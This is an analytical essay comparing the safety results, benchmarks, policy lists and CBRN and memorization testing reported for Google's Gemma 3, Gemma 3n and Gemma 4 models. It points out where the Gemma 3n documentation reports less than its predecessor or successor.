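Much of the Gemma 3n card is copied from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card* (2025). The five limitations, the four risks, the account of data filtering and the three categories of safety test are almost word for word the same. So where the wording of the safety results differs, Google probably changed it on purpose.

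### The safety results side by side

| Point | Gemma 3 card | Gemma 3n card |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, relative to earlier Gemma models | "major improvements" | "safe levels of performance" |
| Policy violations | "minimal" | "minimal" |
| Where the models improved significantly | "ungrounded inferences" | "high severity violations" |
| Inputs | text and images | text, images and audio |
| Language of the prompts | "only English" | "primarily English" |
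| Assurance results reported to the safety council | no qualifier | "notable" results |

Google's overall verdict is weaker for Gemma 3n than for Gemma 3. It reported "major improvements" for Gemma 3, meaning that the model did much better than its predecessors, but only "safe levels" for Gemma 3n, which a model could reach by doing about as well as Gemma 3. The difference may be innocent, since a model that follows a big improvement has less room for another, although Google claimed major improvements again for Gemma 4.

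Gemma 3n's claim about specific violations is arguably stronger than Gemma 3's, because it concerns severe violations, which matter more than most ungrounded inferences. Neither card defines an ungrounded inference, but the term probably means a guess about a person in a picture that the picture doesn't support, such as their religion or job. Because the two cards report on different kinds of violation, readers can't follow either kind from one generation to the next. Gemma 3n might have kept or lost Gemma 3's gains on ungrounded inferences.

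The change from "only" to "primarily" English is a small improvement, because Google must have used at least a few prompts in other languages. The addition of "notable" looks like a slight weakening. For Gemma 3, Google reported assurance results to its Responsibility & Safety Council, but for Gemma 3n someone first chose which results to report. Google may have kept the same practice and only described it more precisely.

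### Benchmarks and image results

The Gemma 3 card has 41 rows of benchmark scores, all for the pre-trained models. Eleven of those tests also appear in the Gemma 3n card, with the same number of worked examples in the prompt. The pre-trained Gemma 3n E4B beats the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on nine of the eleven, which partly supports Google's claim that Gemma 3n outperforms open models of comparable size. However, the two models are comparable only in the memory they need, since E4B has about twice as many parameters in total.

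The biggest difference is in the image results. Google DeepMind lists 15 image tests for Gemma 3, and the Gemma 3n card has none. These four give an idea of what a developer could learn from them:

| Test | What the model has to do | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | answer questions about scanned documents | 72.8 | 82.3 | 85.6 |
| ChartQA | answer questions about charts | 63.6 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
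| TextVQA | read text in photographs | 58.9 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| CountBenchQA | count objects | 26.1 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

In the last row, surprisingly, the 12-billion-parameter model counts objects worse than the model a third of its size, so a developer who paid for the extra memory to build a stock-counting app would have got less accurate counts.

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) adds eight image tests and two video tests for the instruction-tuned models. It also describes an experiment on image resolution that is relevant to Gemma 3n. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on images of three widths, and it scored 31.9 on DocVQA at 256 pixels, 45.4 at 448 and 59.8 at 896.

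Gemma 3n accepts images at 256, 512 or 768 pixels. A developer who chooses the smallest size to save time might therefore lose much of the model's ability to read documents. Gemma 3n has a different image encoder, so the loss could be smaller or larger than in the experiment, and the card has no scores at any of the three sizes to show which.

Google used to publish safety scores. The *Gemma Model Card*, for the first generation, has a table of ten safety benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 44.84 and the 7-billion-parameter model only 31.81. The table doesn't explain which scores are good, but an outsider could look up the tests and run them on another model. That card also lists memorization and CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) among the subjects Google tested. The Gemma 3 card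 omits both, but Google covered them in the technical report.

### Policies, training and violation rates

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists six kinds of content that Google's safety policies are meant to prevent. The Gemma 3n card names only some of them in its description of the tests:

| Policy in the Gemma 3 report | Named among the Gemma 3n tests |
|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and exploitation | yes |
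| Hate speech and harassment | yes |
| Dangerous or malicious content, such as promoting self-harm or giving instructions for harmful activities | no |
| Sexually explicit content | no |
| Personal information that can lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers | no |
| Medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus | no |

Google may have tested Gemma 3n on all six policies in the Gemma 3 report, since the Gemma 3n card's list of test categories is open-ended. But someone building a health app can learn from the report, and not from the card's description of the tests, that Google has a policy on medical advice. The report isn't broader in every way, though, because its six policies don't include bias and stereotyping, which are a test category in both cards.

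The Gemma Team also explains how it trained Gemma 3 to follow the policies. It used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Before this stage, the team removed examples containing unsafe or toxic answers and certain personal information. It also added examples of hedging and refusing, which made the models more accurate on factual questions without lowering their other scores. Gemma 3n probably went through a similar process.

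The report is also clearer about what Google measured. For its baseline safety tests, Google gave the instruction-tuned models a large number of synthetic prompts designed to provoke bad answers. Human raters then labelled whether each answer broke the policies. This produces a policy violation rate, which the Gemma 3n card does not give.

Like the Gemma 3n card, the Gemma 3 report doesn't give a figure for how often the model produces harmful content. It describes the rate only as "significantly low overall" and doesn't give the number of queries or how often the raters agreed. But an outside group could use the report to run a roughly similar test, which is hard to do from the card's mention of "structured evaluations".

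### Tests for dangerous knowledge

Google also tested whether Gemma 3 had knowledge that could help someone make weapons. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) explains that the models' better performance in science and mathematics prompted these tests.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* concludes that the models' knowledge of biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical risks "is low" but gives no scores. Google tested the first three areas with its own multiple-choice questions. It tested knowledge of chemical hazards with an approach developed by Macknight, Aung and Gomes, which the report cites as a personal communication, so readers can't look it up.

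Multiple-choice questions are a reasonable first check, because a model that can't recognise the right answer among several is unlikely to guide someone through a difficult procedure. A high score would have been harder to interpret, since a model can know facts without being able to give working instructions. The tests can't rule out someone training the missing knowledge into a downloaded copy, which is always possible with open weights. Farabet and Warkentin write that the results indicate a low level of risk, which goes a little further than the report, because risk also depends on what people do with the model.

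The report also says that Google upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, its set of rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. The report doesn't say which capabilities Google checked under the framework or how close Gemma 3 came to any limit. The Gemma 3n card doesn't mention the framework or CBRN.

### Tests for memorized text

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, which is a privacy problem if the passages contain personal details. To measure this, the Gemma Team took a large sample of Gemma 3's training text and gave the models 50 tokens from each passage. It then compared the models' continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original. The memorization rate is

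memorization rate = continuations that match the training text ÷ all continuations

The team counted a continuation as exactly memorized if every token matched, and as approximately memorized if it differed by no more than 10%. Gemma 3 memorized much less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models had similar rates, and the smallest model had a lower rate. Approximate memorization was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorization.

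The team then ran the memorized passages through a Google tool that detects personal information, and it found none. This is fairly strong evidence, because the tool flags anything that might be personal and produces many false alarms. But the team doesn't give the number of memorized passages, and the result means less if there were few. The method can also miss text that a model would output if prompted differently.

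These results don't apply to Gemma 3n because it is a different model, trained on about 11 trillion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its training data also included audio, and a test on written passages wouldn't show whether it can repeat something from a recording. Google filtered the training data for both generations, but it reports memorization tests only for Gemma 3.

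### The technical report that Google promised

In May 2025, Gonzalez and Shivanna told developers to expect more about Mix-n-Match, the method for extracting models of intermediate sizes, in an "upcoming technical report". They didn't promise anything about safety. But the Gemma 3 report and the later Gemma 4 report both have safety sections, so a Gemma 3n report would probably have had one too.

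Google doesn't seem to have published a technical report for Gemma 3n. The best evidence is in the reference list of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, from July 2026. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* cites a technical report for each of the first three generations, but for Gemma 3n it cites a page on Google DeepMind's website. The Gemma Team had good reason to cite a report if one existed, because Gemma 4 reuses Gemma 3n's per-layer embeddings and the new report compares the two models on audio.

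The Gemma 3 card lists the Gemma 3 technical report first among its resources, while the Gemma 3n card lists no report on Gemma 3n. On Hugging Face, Google refers readers who want to learn about Gemma 3n's techniques to a blog post and the general documentation. The Gemma 3n card on Google's developer site does link to one technical report, in a passage on training software. Google calls it a paper about the Gemini models, but the link's address is for the Gemma 2 report.

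### Whether tests of a larger model are enough

Google's thinner record for Gemma 3n has a reasonable defence. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that thoroughly testing a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones", and that the Gemma Team will follow this rule of thumb as it releases more open models. The team had already used the rule to justify a shorter set of tests for Gemma 3, keeping the in-depth tests for models that might present a higher risk. The Gemma 3n card doesn't make this argument, so it is unclear whether Google left anything out for this reason.

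The argument works well for CBRN knowledge, as long as Gemma 3n really is less capable than the largest Gemma 3. The obvious comparison is GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing would score 25:

| Model | Score | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 42.4 | no worked examples, step-by-step reasoning |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 30.8 | no worked examples, step-by-step reasoning |
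| Gemma 3 27B, pre-trained | 24.3 | five worked examples, step-by-step reasoning |
| Gemma 3n E4B, instruction-tuned | 23.7 | no worked examples, reasoning not stated |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 58.6 | thinking mode |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.4 | thinking mode |

Gemma 3 27B leads E4B by almost 19 points, but the comparison may not be fair. Step-by-step reasoning usually helps on hard questions, and Google doesn't say whether Gemma 3n used it. The scoring also differs, and Google doesn't explain the measure it lists for Gemma 3n, "RelaxedAccuracy/accuracy". E4B's score is so close to guessing that the model could often have failed to answer in the right format. The pre-trained 27B model scored about the same as E4B, even though the 27B model presumably learned most of its science before instruction tuning.

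Other tests support the same conclusion, however. The pre-trained 27B model outscores the pre-trained E4B on all eleven tests that the two cards share. The instruction-tuned 27B model scores 76.9 on MMLU without worked examples, and the instruction-tuned E4B scores 64.9. E4B could still have more knowledge of one narrow subject, because the models had different training data. But if Gemma 3 27B has little knowledge of how to make weapons, E4B very probably has little too.

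The argument fails for audio, because Gemma 3 doesn't accept sound. Google could instead cite its Gemini models, which accept audio and are far more capable. That comparison would help show that Gemma 3n has no dangerous skills beyond Gemini's, but not that it refuses harmful spoken requests as reliably, because refusals depend on how Google trained each model. The Gemma 3 team says it focused on evaluating that model's new ability to understand images. By the same reasoning, Google should have given audio special attention when evaluating Gemma 3n.

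Policy violations are a problem for the argument even with text, because a less capable model can give harmful answers more often. In SSP-Bench, for example, Gemma 3 12B gave them slightly more often than the 27B model.

The Gemma 3 report contains a second argument that could apply to Gemma 3n. The team expected the release to have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available. Someone who wants help with a weapon has little reason to choose a phone model when better ones are free. But this argument only covers people who set out to misuse a model. A developer whose users include children still needs to know how often the model will say something harmful to them.

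### What Google restored for Gemma 4

The safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* restores some of what was missing for Gemma 3n. It again lists policies, covering child sexual abuse, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment, but omits the Gemma 3 policies on personal information and medical advice. Google again refers to the Frontier Safety Framework and says it used both automated and human evaluations.

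The description of safety training is vaguer than for Gemma 3. The Gemma Team says it took measures during training to align the models with the policies, but the safety section doesn't name the methods. Elsewhere in the report, the team says its general approach after pre-training was similar to Gemma 3's.

Google's safety claim for Gemma 4 no longer covers audio. Google claims minimal violations for text and image prompts only, although three of the five Gemma 4 models accept sound. The team did test audio quality, since the report has detailed scores for transcribing and translating speech. It may have left audio out of the safety claim by mistake. The one sentence about Gemma 3n is still the only claim about audio safety in the documentation for these three generations.

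The report still has no violation rates, and it has no results for memorization or CBRN knowledge. The lack of CBRN results matters more than it did for Gemma 3n, because the Gemma 4 models are much better at science. Gemma 4 E2B, which is small enough for a phone, scores about the same on GPQA Diamond as Gemma 3 27B, and E4B scores 16 points higher. The published finding that Gemma 3 has little CBRN knowledge therefore can't be relied on even for the small Gemma 4 models.

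The largest Gemma 4 model scores 84.3, twice as high as Gemma 3 27B. Google said it tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge because of the model's better science performance, and that reason is far stronger for Gemma 4. Google may well have run the same tests on Gemma 4, since it says that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as the Gemini models, but the report doesn't include the results.
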